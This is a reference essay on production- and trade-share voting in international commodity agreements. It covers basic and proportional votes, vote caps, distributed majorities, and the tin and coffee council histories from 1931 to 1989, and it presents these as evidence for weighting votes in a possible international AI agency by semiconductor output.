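# Production- and trade-share voting in international commodity agreements

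## How votes work in a commodity agreement

An international commodity agreement is a treaty between countries that export a raw material and countries that import it. A council of all the members runs the agreement. Such treaties have covered tin, coffee, cocoa, sugar, wheat, natural rubber and tropical timber, and most share an unusual voting rule. The exporting members together hold 1,000 votes, the importing members hold another 1,000, and within each group a country's votes depend mainly on its share of the trade.

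Governments founding an international AI agency might weight its votes by semiconductor output, much as commodity councils weight theirs by exports and imports. About ninety years of commodity schemes offer evidence on how well such weights work when members dispute the statistics or large traders do not join.

### Unstable prices and single exports

Raw material prices swing widely. FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, attributes this to supply and demand both responding little to price in the short run. Coffee is a clear example, as Bilder, a State Department lawyer who had been in the US delegation that negotiated the 1962 coffee treaty, explained in *The International Coffee Agreement*. A coffee tree takes three to five years to bear fruit and then produces for twenty-five to forty. Most of the grower's costs are for land and planting, so growers generally pick the crop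 whatever the price. Supply therefore can't rise much for several years when demand jumps, and harvests continue when demand falls. Because consumption also changes only gradually, a frost in Brazil or a recession in the United States can move the price sharply.

For many exporting countries, those swings affected the whole economy. In 1961, according to State Department figures that Bilder reproduced, coffee brought in 60 per cent of Guatemala's export earnings, 59 per cent of El Salvador's and 51 per cent of Brazil's. A one-cent fall in the coffee price cost Latin America about 45 million dollars a year in foreign exchange. Such dependence is still common. *The State of Commodity Dependence 2025* (2025), by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, classes a country as dependent when commodities make up more than 60 per cent of its merchandise exports. In 2021–2023, 95 of 143 developing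 economies met that test.

### Quotas and buffer stocks

Governments tried to steady prices with two main tools, export quotas and buffer stocks. An export quota is the amount an exporting member may sell in a given period. If the council sets total quotas close to expected demand, surplus coffee stays in the producers' warehouses and the price holds. A buffer stock is a store of the commodity whose manager, acting for the council, buys when the price nears an agreed floor and sells when it nears an agreed ceiling. This works until the money or the stock runs out. Treaty provisions that let a council intervene in either way are called economic clauses. Under a third arrangement, used for wheat, exporters promised to sell set amounts at no more than a ceiling price, and importers promised to buy set amounts at no less than a floor price.

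Exporters are likely to exceed their quotas unless someone enforces them. Under the 1962 coffee agreement, every shipment from a member had to carry a certificate of origin showing which country produced the coffee, and importing members agreed to turn away other members' coffee that arrived without one. A government that enforces foreign quotas at its own ports will want a say in how large they are. Exporters and importers also want different quotas and price ranges, since a figure that suits Brazil costs American coffee drinkers money, and the council has to settle on one. Votes were weighted to reflect how much each country had at stake. Bilder counted weighted voting among the concessions on sovereignty that governments would make in economic treaties but tended to refuse in political ones.

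Governments created nearly thirty of these agreements in the twentieth century, according to the World Bank's *New shocks, old tools*. Before the Second World War, the members were typically all producers. Importers joined after the war, and the postwar agreements covered about 65 per cent of world production on average. None of the agreements managed prices permanently. The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* reports that the coffee, sugar and tin schemes broke down in the 1980s, cocoa's in 1993 and rubber's in 1999. It is less clear whether the agreements steadied prices while they lasted. Baffes, Nagle and Streifel (2026), in *Policy Lessons from International Commodity Agreements*, concluded that the non-oil agreements often amplified volatility. But when the World Bank compared years with and without an agreement, it found that prices were steadier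 for tin and wheat, more volatile for sugar and about the same for the other commodities. That comparison cannot separate an agreement's effect from that of other events in those years.

Several of the councils continued after their economic clauses ended, and now collect statistics and host discussions. The law governing the Common Fund for Commodities, which governments set up partly to finance buffer stocks, has since changed too. The fund's 1980 treaty defined a commodity agreement as one whose parties "include producers and consumers covering the bulk of world trade". The United Nations' *Agreement Establishing the Common Fund for Commodities* (2026) includes amendments, in force since 10 January 2026, that removed both this definition and the fund's buffer-stock role. The councils' voting rules have changed much less.

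### Two categories with equal totals

Every member belongs to one of two categories. The Irish Treaty Series' *International Coffee Agreement* (2007), the text of the 1994 coffee treaty, defines an exporting member as a country whose coffee exports exceed its imports, and an importing member as one whose imports exceed its exports. Tin and timber treaties call the two categories "producing" and "consuming" or "consumer" members. The test is less simple for a country that both grows a commodity and processes what others grow. UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026), the newest of these treaties, therefore lets a cocoa grower that imports more than it exports choose to be an exporting member if its production exceeds either its imports or its domestic consumption. One annex of that treaty lists Malaysia among the importers of cocoa, and another lists it among the exporting members.

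Vote parity means that exporters and importers each hold the same total, normally 1,000 votes, however many members each side has. The tin schemes of the 1930s had no such rule. Under parity, a new importing member takes votes from the other importers and none from the exporters, so neither side can increase its share of the votes by adding members. The totals also don't depend on how much of the world's trade each side represents. If the exporting members account for nearly all world exports and the importing members for only half of world imports, each side still has 1,000 votes.

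### Dividing the 1,000 votes

Within a category the division usually has two steps. Each member first receives a few basic votes, the same number for everyone and often five. The remaining votes are proportional votes, and members receive them according to their share of the category's trade. For a category with *n* members and *b* basic votes each, a member's total is:

**votes = b + (1,000 − n·b) × share**

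In an invented example, four exporters hold 50, 30, 12 and 8 per cent of the group's exports. Each gets five basic votes, which leaves 980 of the group's 1,000 votes to divide by share. Exporter A therefore gets 5 + 980 × 0.50 = 495 votes. The treaties do not permit fractions of a vote, so results that are not whole numbers must be rounded.

| Exporter | Share of exports | Votes without a cap | Votes with a cap of 400 |
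|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 495 | 400 |
| B | 30% | 299 | 356 |
| C | 12% | 123 | 145 |
| D | 8% | 83 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Basic votes shift a little weight from large traders to small ones. A member gets more votes than it would by share alone whenever its share is below 1/*n*, which here is 25 per cent. C and D therefore gain about three votes each, at the expense of A and B. The effect grows with the number of members. With 23 exporters, five basic votes each add up to 115, and even a country that exports almost nothing gets five. The 2026 cocoa treaty gives basic votes only to exporters; importers divide their 1,000 votes by share alone, subject to a minimum of five each.

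A vote cap is the most votes that one member may hold in its category. In the last column of the table, the cap is 400, so A gives up 95 votes, and the other members receive them in proportion to their own shares. B has 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so it gets 57 of the 95 votes. If that had pushed B over 400, the council would have had to repeat the redistribution. A cap of 400 works only if the category has at least three members, because two members at the cap would hold only 800 votes between them.

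The cap changes which exporters can form a majority, which takes at least 501 of the exporters' votes. Without a cap, A reaches that figure with any one partner, even D, the smallest, while B, C and D can outvote A only if all three vote together. With the cap, A and D together have 499 votes, just short of a majority, while B and C have 501 and can form one on their own.

The treaty fixes every number in the formula except the share, which needs new statistics every year. Treaties differ over what the share should measure. The 1994 coffee treaty used the average volume of exports or imports over four calendar years. The cocoa treaty uses three years of net exports, with butter, powder and paste converted to their equivalent in beans. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024) allocates half of the proportional votes by volume and half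 by value, which favours countries that sell expensive coffee over countries that sell a lot of it cheaply. Averaging protects a member from losing its votes after one bad harvest, but a newcomer may have to wait three or four years before its votes match its trade.

Votes can also determine how much members pay. Under the 1994 coffee treaty, each member's share of the administrative budget equalled its share of all votes. Exporter A would therefore pay 24.75 per cent of the budget without a cap and 20 per cent with one. B, C and D would together pay the whole difference, because they receive all of A's surplus votes and the importers' total stays at 1,000. The 2022 treaty ends this link and charges members directly by the volume and value of their trade.

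### Majorities on both sides

A distributed majority requires a majority of exporting members' votes and a majority of importing members' votes, counted separately. Suppose a motion to raise the price range wins all 1,000 exporter votes and 400 of the 1,000 importer votes. It fails despite winning 70 per cent of all votes, because the importers rejected it by 600 to 400. Any group with 500 votes in one category, a quarter of the total, can block a motion this way.

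Councils generally count only the votes that members cast, so abstentions can change the result. If importers with 250 of those 600 opposing votes abstained, the motion would pass on the importing side by 400 to 350.

For more important decisions, many treaties require two thirds of the votes on each side. The 1994 coffee treaty had both a distributed simple majority and a distributed two-thirds majority, and the UK government's *Grains Trade Convention* (2019) has the two-thirds version, which it calls a "special vote". The 2022 coffee treaty has a single threshold of 70 per cent on each side. Sugar is an exception, because a special vote in the UK government's *International Sugar Agreement* (2023) does not count exporters and importers separately. It requires two thirds of the votes cast, and these must come from at least two thirds of the members present and voting. The motion with 70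 per cent of the votes would meet the first requirement, but would pass only if enough members had voted for it to meet the second.

When a decision needs a two-thirds majority, a cap meant to restrain the largest exporter can give the next largest a veto. If everyone votes, a member needs 334 votes in its category to block the decision. In the invented example, only A had enough votes before the cap. After the cap, A still has enough, with 400, and so does B, whose votes rise from 299 to 356.

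Treaty drafters anticipated lone vetoes and handled them in different ways. Under the coffee text in the Irish Treaty Series, if three or fewer members on one side blocked a two-thirds majority, the council could vote again within 48 hours. It could vote a third time if two or fewer members then blocked the proposal, which counted as adopted if only one member still blocked it at the third vote. The 2026 cocoa treaty favours the objector more, because a proposal fails if it is still blocked after one repeat vote. When consensus fails, all decisions under that treaty need a two-thirds majority on each side, so an exporter at the cap of 400 votes, such as Côte d'Ivoire in the treaty's list, can block any proposal that comes to a full vote.

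A member can also block a decision by staying away. Under the 2022 coffee treaty, the council can take decisions only if the members present hold at least two thirds of the votes in each category. If they still do not after two postponements, the matter waits for the next session. The treaty caps each member's votes at just under two thirds of its category, so a single member with a large share of trade could hold enough votes to prevent a decision by being absent. Both of the newest treaties tell the council to seek consensus before it votes. The vote weights then matter mostly as a threat, since members can work out who would win.

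### The order of the reference

The next section covers tin from 1931 to 1981, a history that shows how buyers gained equal votes. The report then turns to coffee, where votes governed export quotas from 1962 to 1989, and to the certificates and statistics that decided each country's share. Cocoa and tropical timber add variants of the basic rule, including limits on who may vote on what and votes based on standing forest. Two sections then cover the large producers and buyers who stayed outside the agreements and the failure of the International Tin Council in 1985. Sections on the coffee and cocoa councils after 1989, which no longer control the market, and on the European Union's position as a single voter bring the commodity record up to 2026. The last three sections cover how to measure semiconductor output, how to divide the chip trade into exporters, importers and outsiders, and what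 conclusions the commodity record can support.

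## Tin, 1931 to 1981: from a producers' cartel to equal votes for buyers

In 1931 the governments that controlled most of the world's tin mines agreed to restrict exports, and the countries that bought the tin had no vote. From 1956 the buying countries held half the votes on a new council. In the late 1970s they used those votes to refuse the producers a higher price range.

### A scheme run by producers

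Demand for tin fell steeply after the crash of 1929, above all in the United States. According to Witzig's US Bureau of Mines circular, *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, companies with about a fifth of world output had already formed an association to keep surplus tin off the market. It failed because too many producers stayed outside it, and voluntary cuts failed as well.

Governments then made the cuts compulsory. On 20 February 1931 a minister told the British Parliament that Malaya and Nigeria could pass laws to limit tin production and exports from 1 March, subject to talks with Bolivia and the Netherlands East Indies (Hansard, 1931). A week later, negotiators meeting at the Colonial Office in London provisionally settled the details. They represented those four territories, and one of the two Bolivians was Antenor Patiño, whose family owned the country's largest tin company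 (Hansard, 1935).

Each territory had a standard tonnage, and a committee of the producers set the quota as a percentage of it. In early 1937 the quota was 100 per cent, which Time's *Tin Cartel* described as practically the same as production in 1929. Malaya could export 71,940 tons a year, Bolivia 46,490 and the Dutch East Indies 36,330. Siam, which had nearly broken up the scheme by demanding more, settled for 18,000. The Belgian Congo received 13,200 tons instead of its standard 7,000. Quotas therefore depended partly on past output and partly on bargaining.

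The last agreement in the series, the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement for the International Control of the Production and Export of Tin* (1942), gave Malaya five votes, Bolivia and the Netherlands Indies four each, and the Belgian Congo and Nigeria two each. A proposal normally needed ten of the 17 votes to pass. The weights followed tonnage only loosely. Malaya had 41 per cent of the standard tonnage and 29 per cent of the votes, while Nigeria had 7 per cent of the tonnage and 12 per cent of the votes. Britain represented both Malaya and Nigeria, so it had seven votes and needed either Bolivia or the Netherlands Indies to reach ten. Bolivia, the Netherlands Indies and the Belgian Congo together had ten votes, so they could outvote Britain if all three agreed.

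The committee could vote to raise or lower the quota for everyone, but it could only recommend changes to the standard tonnages, and those changes needed every government's consent. Japan already occupied Malaya and the Netherlands Indies when the governments signed in September 1942, so the agreement had little tin to regulate.

Buyers could attend but not vote. Under the agreement of 1937, American and British representatives advised the committee on behalf of the two largest consuming countries. The United States complained through them that the committee had set prices too high, and warned that manufacturers would use less tin or switch to other materials. It wanted a firm estimate of production costs as the basis for a reasonable price range. Witzig found that nobody carried out such a cost study while the schemes lasted. The 1942 agreement invited two people to represent American consumers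 and one to represent all other consumers, and asked for their advice on world stocks and consumption, but not on price.

### Equal voice

The postwar rules for commodity agreements came from the Havana Charter of 1948, a treaty meant to create an international trade organisation. The main trading countries never ratified it, but governments treated its principles as authoritative. Its chapter on commodities let governments control trade in a commodity only when the market would not correct in time a surplus that harmed producers or widespread unemployment among workers. It also required equal votes for consuming and producing countries. Notes from 1947 on a draft of this rule, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, allow "no more than two groups of countries within an agreement", with an "equal voice" on matters of substance. Countries that produced and consumed a great deal but traded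 little did not fit naturally into either group, and under the draft described in the notes they would have only "an appropriate voice".

The wheat agreement of the late 1940s gave 1,000 votes to the exporters and 1,000 to the importers. Within each group, countries held votes in proportion to the sales or purchases they had guaranteed for that crop year, so an importer that had guaranteed a tenth of its group's purchases held about 100 votes. Each country had at least one vote, but there were no basic votes, and the council redistributed votes whenever the guarantees changed. Basing votes on guarantees left little room for dispute over statistics. A government that wanted more votes had to promise to buy or sell more wheat, which could be expensive if the market moved against it.

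Equal vote totals did not by themselves protect either side. The wheat council made its ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast, counting exporters and importers together. If every exporter backed a motion, one importer's vote was enough to pass it. A distributed majority prevents this, and the tin governments chose it for their most important decisions.

An international study group on tin, set up in 1948, wrote four drafts of a new agreement. A United Nations conference in Geneva approved the last of them in 1953, and it took effect on 1 July 1956. Consumers got their 1,000 votes even though, as Rogers (1990) explains in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, they refused to help pay for the buffer stock. The council therefore kept two accounts, one for administrative costs, which all members shared, and one for the stock, which the producers alone had to finance. Consumers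 could thus vote on the price at which the producers' money would be spent. The consuming members also accounted for only about half of world consumption, whereas the producing members mined about 90 per cent of the world's tin.

### The tin formula

The first postwar treaty, the UK Treaty Series' *International Tin Agreement* (1956), gave each member five basic votes, which tin treaties call initial votes. If more than 30 consumers joined, each would get fewer, so that their basic votes never exceeded 150 in total. The treaty divided the producers' remaining votes by percentages listed in an annex, and the consumers' by tonnages that the council revised each year using the previous three years' net imports and consumption. The UK Treaty Series' *Second International Tin Agreement* (1962) based the consumers' tonnages on consumption alone.

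The annex to the first treaty shows why the drafters wanted a vote cap. The United States used 74,310 of the 136,183 tons on the consumers' list, or 55 per cent. The formula gave it 501 votes, a majority of the consumers' side, so it could have blocked every decision that needed a distributed majority. The treaty capped each member at 490 votes and divided the excess 11 votes among the other consumers. However, the United States did not join until 1976. The Second Agreement lowered the cap to 450, and the Fifth used the same figure.

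Under the First Agreement, a producer's percentage in the annex determined its votes, its share of the export quota and its contribution to the buffer stock. A country with a higher percentage therefore had more influence and could export more, but it also had to contribute more.

At first, these percentages were revised by negotiation. Every year the council was to cut each producer's percentage by a twentieth, so that Malaya's would fall from 36.61 to 34.78, and then share out the five percentage points this released among producers that applied for them. Under the treaty, the council had to favour the most economic sources of supply, while avoiding serious social dislocation and considering areas with "abnormal disabilities". Bolivia fits that description, because its high-altitude, hard-rock mines had higher costs than any other member's. The decision needed a majority on both sides,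 and if the council could not reach one, every producer kept its old percentage.

By the 1970s a formula had replaced the annual bargaining. Under the United Nations Treaty Series' *Fifth International Tin Agreement* (1976), each producer's percentage followed its mine production, measured at first over four quarters, a year later over 24 months and after that over 36. The calculation left out any quarter with export controls, so a producer did not lose votes for obeying a tight quota. After the first recalculation, no producer could lose more than a tenth of its percentage in twelve months. The council could also make exceptions for events such as a long strike or a major power failure. Smelting did not count, so a country earned no votes by processing imported ore.

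Countries that both mined and used a lot of tin needed separate treatment. Australia's votes depended on its exports instead of its output. The Soviet Union, a major producer, joined as a consumer. It did not publish its consumption and asked the council to use estimated imports, which reduced its votes. In 1979 it had 60 votes and the United Kingdom had 73, although Witzig's figures for 1976 put Soviet consumption at about 21,000 tonnes and British consumption at about 13,000.

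The table compares the votes that the 1975 negotiating conference wrote into the Fifth Agreement with those that Witzig gives for late 1979.

| Member | Share, 1975 | Votes, 1975 | Share, 1979 | Votes, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Producers** | | | | |
| Malaysia | 43.60% | 426 | 37.06% | 363 |
| Bolivia | 18.06% | 179 | 19.04% | 189 |
| Indonesia | 13.71% | 138 | 15.95% | 159 |
| Thailand | 12.55% | 126 | 16.76% | 167 |
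| Australia | 4.37% | 47 | 6.67% | 69 |
| Nigeria | 4.17% | 45 | 2.30% | 27 |
| Zaire | 3.54% | 39 | 2.22% | 26 |
| **Consumers** | | | | |
| United States | 29.56% | 259 | 28.42% | 257 |
| Japan | 18.55% | 165 | 18.12% | 165 |
| West Germany | 8.16% | 75 | 8.24% | 78 |
| United Kingdom | 8.10% | 75 | 7.64% | 73 |
| France | 6.09% | 57 | 6.04% | 58 |
| Soviet Union | 3.21% | 33 | 6.23% | 60 |
| Others (22, then 17) | 26.33% | 336 | 25.31% | 309 |

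In 1975 the seven producers each had five basic votes, which left 965 of the 1,000 to be divided by percentage share. Malaysia's 43.60 per cent gave it 421 of these after rounding, and its five basic votes brought its total to 426. The same calculation with its 1979 share gives 363.

Malaysia lost 63 votes in four years and Thailand gained 41, but Malaysia could still form a majority of the producers' votes with any one of Bolivia, Indonesia or Thailand. Among the consumers, the United States, Japan and West Germany together held exactly 500 votes in 1979, just enough to block a proposal.

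### Which decisions needed which majority

| Decision | First Agreement | Fifth Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Matters with no special rule | Majority of all votes cast, counted together | Majority on each side |
| Floor and ceiling prices | Majority on each side | Majority on each side |
| Export control | Majority on each side | Majority on each side |
| Producers' percentages | Majority on each side for the yearly reallocation | Set by formula; two thirds on each side to waive or change it |
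| Borrowing against the buffer stock's tin | Not allowed | Majority of consumers' votes and all producers' votes |
| Bringing an amendment into force | All producers' votes and two thirds of consumers' | All producers' votes and two thirds of consumers' |

The rules in the last two rows do not give producers and consumers equal power. Under the Fifth Agreement, Zaire could block an amendment or a loan with its 26 votes, while the United States, with 257, could not block either on its own. The rule on loans probably exists because producers were liable for the buffer stock.

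The council also could not normally start a period of export quotas unless the buffer stock was likely to hold at least 10,000 tonnes of tin, or 5,000 after a break in controls. Lowering those figures required two thirds of the producers' votes and two thirds of the buyers' votes. Producers therefore had to put money into buying surplus tin before the council could restrict exports.

When the council could not agree, the old floor and ceiling prices stayed in force, and exports remained unrestricted unless the council had voted to limit them.

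### The price range, 1976 to 1980

The United States joined the Fifth Agreement in 1976 and opposed every increase in the price range that producers proposed, but it soon found it couldn't block them alone. In December 1976 the producers asked to raise the floor price by 10 per cent and the ceiling by 14 per cent, while the United States was ready to accept increases of 5 and 8 per cent. The council settled on 7.5 and 12 per cent, with only the United States voting against.

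In January 1978 the producers proposed raising the floor price of tin by 200 Malaysian dollars per picul (an Asian unit of about 60 kilograms) and the ceiling by 100. The United States, Japan, West Germany, Canada and Hungary voted no. Together they held 540 of the consumers' votes according to the 1975 list, so the motion failed. A similar proposal failed in April, with the United Kingdom replacing Hungary among the opponents.

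A panel of four producers and four consumers advised the council on the price range, but the panel could not agree either. By July 1978 the producers wanted a floor of 1,500 dollars and a ceiling of 1,900, while the United States would accept a floor of 1,250 and a ceiling of 1,700. Neither side could pass its own figures, so they settled in private on 1,350 and 1,700, and the producers promised to wait a year before asking for more. The council adopted the deal without a vote, over Bolivia's objections.

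When the year was up, the council raised the floor to 1,500 and the ceiling to 1,950. The United States, West Germany and the United Kingdom voted against, as did Bolivia, which thought the increase too small. The three consumers had 408 votes. Japan, whose 165 votes would have been enough to defeat the motion, did not join them this time. In January 1980 the consumers rejected another request, for a floor of 1,950 and a ceiling of 2,400, and in April the two sides agreed on a 10 per cent rise.

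That year, in talks on the next agreement, the producers also proposed raising the basic votes from five per member to fifteen. With 23 consumers, this would have set aside 345 of the consumers' 1,000 votes as basic votes, leaving the rest to be divided by share. The United States, Japan and West Germany would have dropped from 500 votes to 403 and lost their joint veto. There were only seven producers, so the same change would have moved far fewer votes among them. The United States responded by proposing one basic vote per member, which would have given it 22 more votes and Malaysia only about five. Each side presented its plan as a rule for all members, but both plans would mainly have changed the balance among consumers.

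### Protection or deadlock

Equal votes gave buyers the power to block proposals, which they had lacked in the 1930s. Under the 1942 rules, a committee of producers could have adopted any of the proposals that failed in 1978. In July of that year, consumers used their votes to hold the floor price to 1,350 dollars, a tenth below what the producers had asked for. Equal voting also helped bring the United States, the largest buyer, into the agreement. When Secretary of State Henry Kissinger announced in 1975 that the United States would sign, he praised "its balanced voting system".

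Plodpradista was more critical in *The International Tin Council and Its Alternatives*, a master's thesis at the Colorado School of Mines. With equal votes, either side could stop the other from changing course, and the council would not have lasted if both had voted only for their own interests. Plodpradista thought it survived because consumer governments had diplomatic reasons to give way. American policy offers some support for this. The administration joined for the sake of relations with developing countries, against the recommendation of an interdepartmental task force.

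The voting record fits the argument less well. After joining, the United States opposed increases on economic grounds, but the council still raised the price range every year from 1976 to 1980. The longest refusal in those years lasted about six months. Plodpradista also believed that changing the range required two thirds of each side's votes. The treaty required only a simple majority on each side, which made a change harder to block.

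The buffer stock ran out of tin in early 1977 as its manager tried to defend the ceiling. From then until the end of 1980, the market price stayed in the upper part of the range or above it, where the manager could not rebuild the stock. If the council had raised the range faster, it could have bought tin to sell at the next peak. The consumers' veto kept the official prices down but did little to lower the price buyers paid.

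Even with equal votes, consumers were less protected than producers. During the first four agreements, tin traded above the ceiling for 49 months and below the floor for one. The council could defend the floor with both the buffer stock and export quotas, but it had only the buffer stock to defend the ceiling, and Rogers judged that stock too small from the start. Consumers could vote down a higher ceiling, but the council could not enforce the existing one without enough tin to sell. Quotas sometimes made matters worse for consumers. From September 1968 to the end of 1969, the council restricted exports while the London price rose by about a quarter.

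The harm from a deadlock depends on which way prices are moving. If the range stays too low in a rising market, the manager sells all the tin and is left holding cash. Rogers notes that this was even profitable in the early years, because the council had bought the tin cheaply. If the range stays too high in a falling market, the manager spends all the cash on tin that is losing value. The old range stays in force until both sides agree to change it, so consumers can delay an increase and producers can delay a cut. Almost every dispute up to 1981 was over an increase. Under the Sixth Agreement the market turned downward, and the council ran out of money in 1985.

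## Coffee, 1962 to 1989: votes tied to export quotas

Coffee governments fought hardest over how to divide the market, whereas members of the tin council argued mostly about price. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, an exporting country's proportional votes were based on its export quota, and the council set quotas by voting. Further agreements followed in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By the 1983 agreement, these votes were based on exports instead, but quotas still limited what most members could export. The quota system ended in July 1989.

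### Dividing the market

Coffee exporters first tried quotas without the importers. Seven Latin American countries agreed on quarterly limits in 1957, fifteen signed a successor agreement in 1958, and France and Portugal brought in their African territories a year later. According to Bilder, the exporters set their quotas higher than the market could absorb, and some exceeded even those. The wholesale price fell from about 79 cents a pound in 1954 to under 35 cents in 1962.

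In July 1962, 58 countries met in New York to negotiate a wider treaty, and each exporter argued for a way of setting quotas that would raise its own. Brazil, Colombia and other established producers wanted shares to follow available supply and past sales. African producers, whose plantations were younger, wanted potential output to count and shares to shift with demand. Smaller countries wanted their dependence on coffee taken into account. One proposal would have applied quotas only to countries with at least 5 per cent of world exports, which meant Brazil, Colombia and, in some years, Angola and Côte d'Ivoire.

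The compromise based each country's quota on its average exportable production over two or four recent years, whichever the country preferred, minus a percentage that was generally larger for larger producers. Bargaining changed many of the results. The main delegations struck the final deal at about 5.30 a.m. on 24 August, after the chairman threatened to close the conference without a treaty. Last-minute concessions pushed total quotas above forecast demand, so the treaty limited first-year exports to 99 per cent of the quotas.

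The agreed figures, called basic export quotas, totalled 45.6 million bags of 60 kilograms, divided among 36 countries. Brazil had 18 million bags, or 39.5 per cent, and Colombia had 6 million, or 13.2 per cent. Côte d'Ivoire came third with 5.1 per cent. The basic quota fixed a country's share of the market. Each year the council estimated world demand and let every exporter ship the same percentage of its basic quota.

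Brazil's share was higher than the 36 per cent of world exports it had supplied in 1961–62. However, Brazil had 48 per cent of the coffee available for export that year, so it had to keep a great deal in its warehouses.

### The votes of 1962

Each side had the usual 1,000 votes. Each member received five basic votes, up to a total of 150 per side, the same limit that the first tin treaty had set for consumers. Exporters divided the rest in proportion to their basic export quotas, and importers divided theirs in proportion to their imports over the previous three years. No member could hold more than 400 votes.

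Bilder put Brazil's entitlement at about 380 votes. Colombia, with a third of Brazil's basic quota, would have had about 130. Yemen, with a basic quota of 77,000 bags, would have had about seven, five of them basic votes. The United States accounted for almost 52 per cent of world imports. With votes divided among the 22 importing countries that signed the treaty, the formula would have given it nearly 500, which the cap reduced to 400.

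Quotas and most other important matters needed two thirds of the votes on each side, so 334 votes on one side were enough to block them. Some delegations proposed a cap of 300 votes per country, which would have prevented any country from blocking a decision alone. Brazil and the United States refused, because they wanted a veto over decisions that affected them more than anyone else. The conference settled on a cap of 400 and added a rule that a single member could not defeat a proposal that everyone else on its side supported. Brazil and the United States therefore each needed at least one other member on their side to block a proposal, but that member could be very small. Brazil, with 380 votes, could have blocked one with only the support of Yemen, which had seven.

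Importers also obtained two lower thresholds as protection against high prices. If the price moved sharply within a short period, a simple majority on each side could change the quotas. If the cause appeared to be market rigging, the council needed only a simple majority of all votes combined, so the importers could act with the support of a single exporter.

### From basic quotas to past exports

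Under the 1962 rules, most of an exporter's votes depended on its basic quota. The basic quotas could not change until September 1965, and they stayed in force after that unless members agreed on new ones. The drafters had in mind the sugar agreement, whose quotas had expired in 1961 when its members could not agree on replacements. The coffee rule prevented a similar lapse, but under it a country could grow more coffee without gaining quota or votes. Such a country could ask the council for a waiver or leave the agreement at ninety days' notice.

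The 1968 treaty gave some small exporters fixed amounts instead of basic quotas. For the first year, these included 60,000 bags for Liberia, 51,000 for Ghana and 25,000 for Jamaica, according to an International Coffee Organization document of February 1968 that contains the treaty's text.

The 1976 agreement introduced a more formal method of sharing the quota, in the hope of ending the disputes. Arnold's (1987) master's thesis in economics, *The International Coffee Agreement: An Analysis of a Successful Cartelization Effort*, describes how the method worked under the 1983 agreement. The council first set aside a small amount for minor exporters. It divided at least 70 per cent of the remainder by percentages set in a treaty annex. The rest, normally 30 per cent, went to members in proportion to the coffee stocks that the organisation had verified. Changing the 70–30 division required two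 thirds of the votes on each side.

The total quota now depended less on voting. The council still chose a price range each year, but quotas rose automatically when a fifteen-day average of the market price reached the top of the range, and fell when it reached the bottom. If the price stayed high long enough, the quotas were suspended. The council therefore did not have to vote every time the price moved, but the automatic changes did not settle the argument over shares.

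By then the basis of the votes had also changed. Arnold reports that members' votes under the 1983 agreement depended essentially on their shares of exports or imports. The 1994 treaty used a similar formula, with a four-year average of exports, according to the copy in the Supreme Court of the Philippines Library.

### How quotas fed back into votes

Basing votes on exports sounds more flexible than basing them on quotas. While quotas were in force, however, they largely determined exports, so votes and quotas affected each other in a loop:

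1. The council decided the rules for sharing the quota, with two thirds of the votes on each side.
2. Each exporter could sell to importing members only as much as its quota allowed.
3. Those sales went into the export statistics.
4. The statistics determined each exporter's votes in later years.
5. Exporters used those votes in the next negotiation over shares.

An invented example shows how the loop affects a growing exporter. Thirty exporters share a total quota of 40 million bags, and one of them, G, has 6 per cent of the group's exports, quota and verified stocks. Its quota is therefore 2.4 million bags, and it holds 2.4 million of the 40 million bags in stock. Each exporter has 5 basic votes, 150 in all, and G also gets 6 per cent of the other 850, which gives it 5 + 850 × 0.06 = 56 votes.

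New trees then raise G's crop from 2.4 million bags to 4 million, while the other exporters still produce 37.6 million. G can still sell only 2.4 million in the first year, so it stores the other 1.6 million. Its stocks are now 4 million out of 41.6 million, or 9.6 per cent.

The council divides the next year's quota by the 70–30 rule. G gets 6 per cent of the fixed 28 million bags (1.68 million) and 9.6 per cent of the 12 million that depend on stocks (1.15 million). Its new quota is 2.83 million bags, or 7.1 per cent of the total. G's crop has grown by 67 per cent and its quota by 18 per cent.

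The next table gives G's votes, calculated from a four-year average of exports. The second row shows a case with no quotas, in which all thirty exporters sell their whole crops.

| | G's share of exports | Votes after one year | Votes after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the new quota | 7.1% | 58 | 65 |
| Without quotas | 9.6% | 64 | 87 |

After four years G has lost 22 votes out of 1,000 because of the quota, which would rarely change a result. The larger obstacle is the fixed 70 per cent. To raise its percentage in the annex, G would need at least 667 exporter votes, and it has 58. The other 609 would have to come from countries whose own percentages would mostly fall if G's rose. A country in G's position gains more by holding stocks, which increase its quota without a vote, but it must pay to store coffee that it can't sell.

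### Votes and voting power

The political scientist Robert Bates and his co-author Donald Lien recognised that a country's vote count can be a poor guide to its influence. In *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement* (1984), they treated the council as a weighted voting game. They worked out which divisions of the 1982 quotas rational members should have accepted, and tested this against the proposals that had passed or failed. In *On the Operations of the International Coffee Agreement* (1985), they related countries' quotas to their voting power, measured by the Shapley value.

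The Shapley value measures how often a member's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose that members join a coalition one at a time, in random order, until it has enough votes to win. A member's power is the proportion of all possible orders in which it is the one that completes the majority. With *N* members, where *t* is the size of a winning coalition that would lose without member *i*, the formula is:

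**power of *i* = sum of (*t* − 1)! × (*N* − *t*)! / *N*! over all such coalitions**

The first section's example of four exporters, with a cap of 400 votes, shows how far power can differ from votes. Bates and Lien counted a coalition as winning if it had more than two thirds of the votes, which here means at least 667. The last column also applies the 1962 rule that no member can defeat a proposal alone.

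| Exporter | Votes | Power with a two-thirds majority | Power if one member cannot block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 50% | 33% |
| B | 356 | 50% | 33% |
| C | 145 | 0% | 17% |
| D | 99 | 0% | 17% |

A and B together have 756 votes, enough to pass a proposal without C or D. If either A or B refuses, the other three exporters cannot reach 667. C and D therefore have almost a quarter of the votes but no power. Under the 1962 rule, A can't defeat a proposal unless another exporter also opposes it, so the votes of C and D can decide the result. The coffee council had dozens of exporters, which gave small members more chances to complete a majority than they have in this example. Even so, the rule against lone vetoes could help a small exporter more than a few additional basic votes would.

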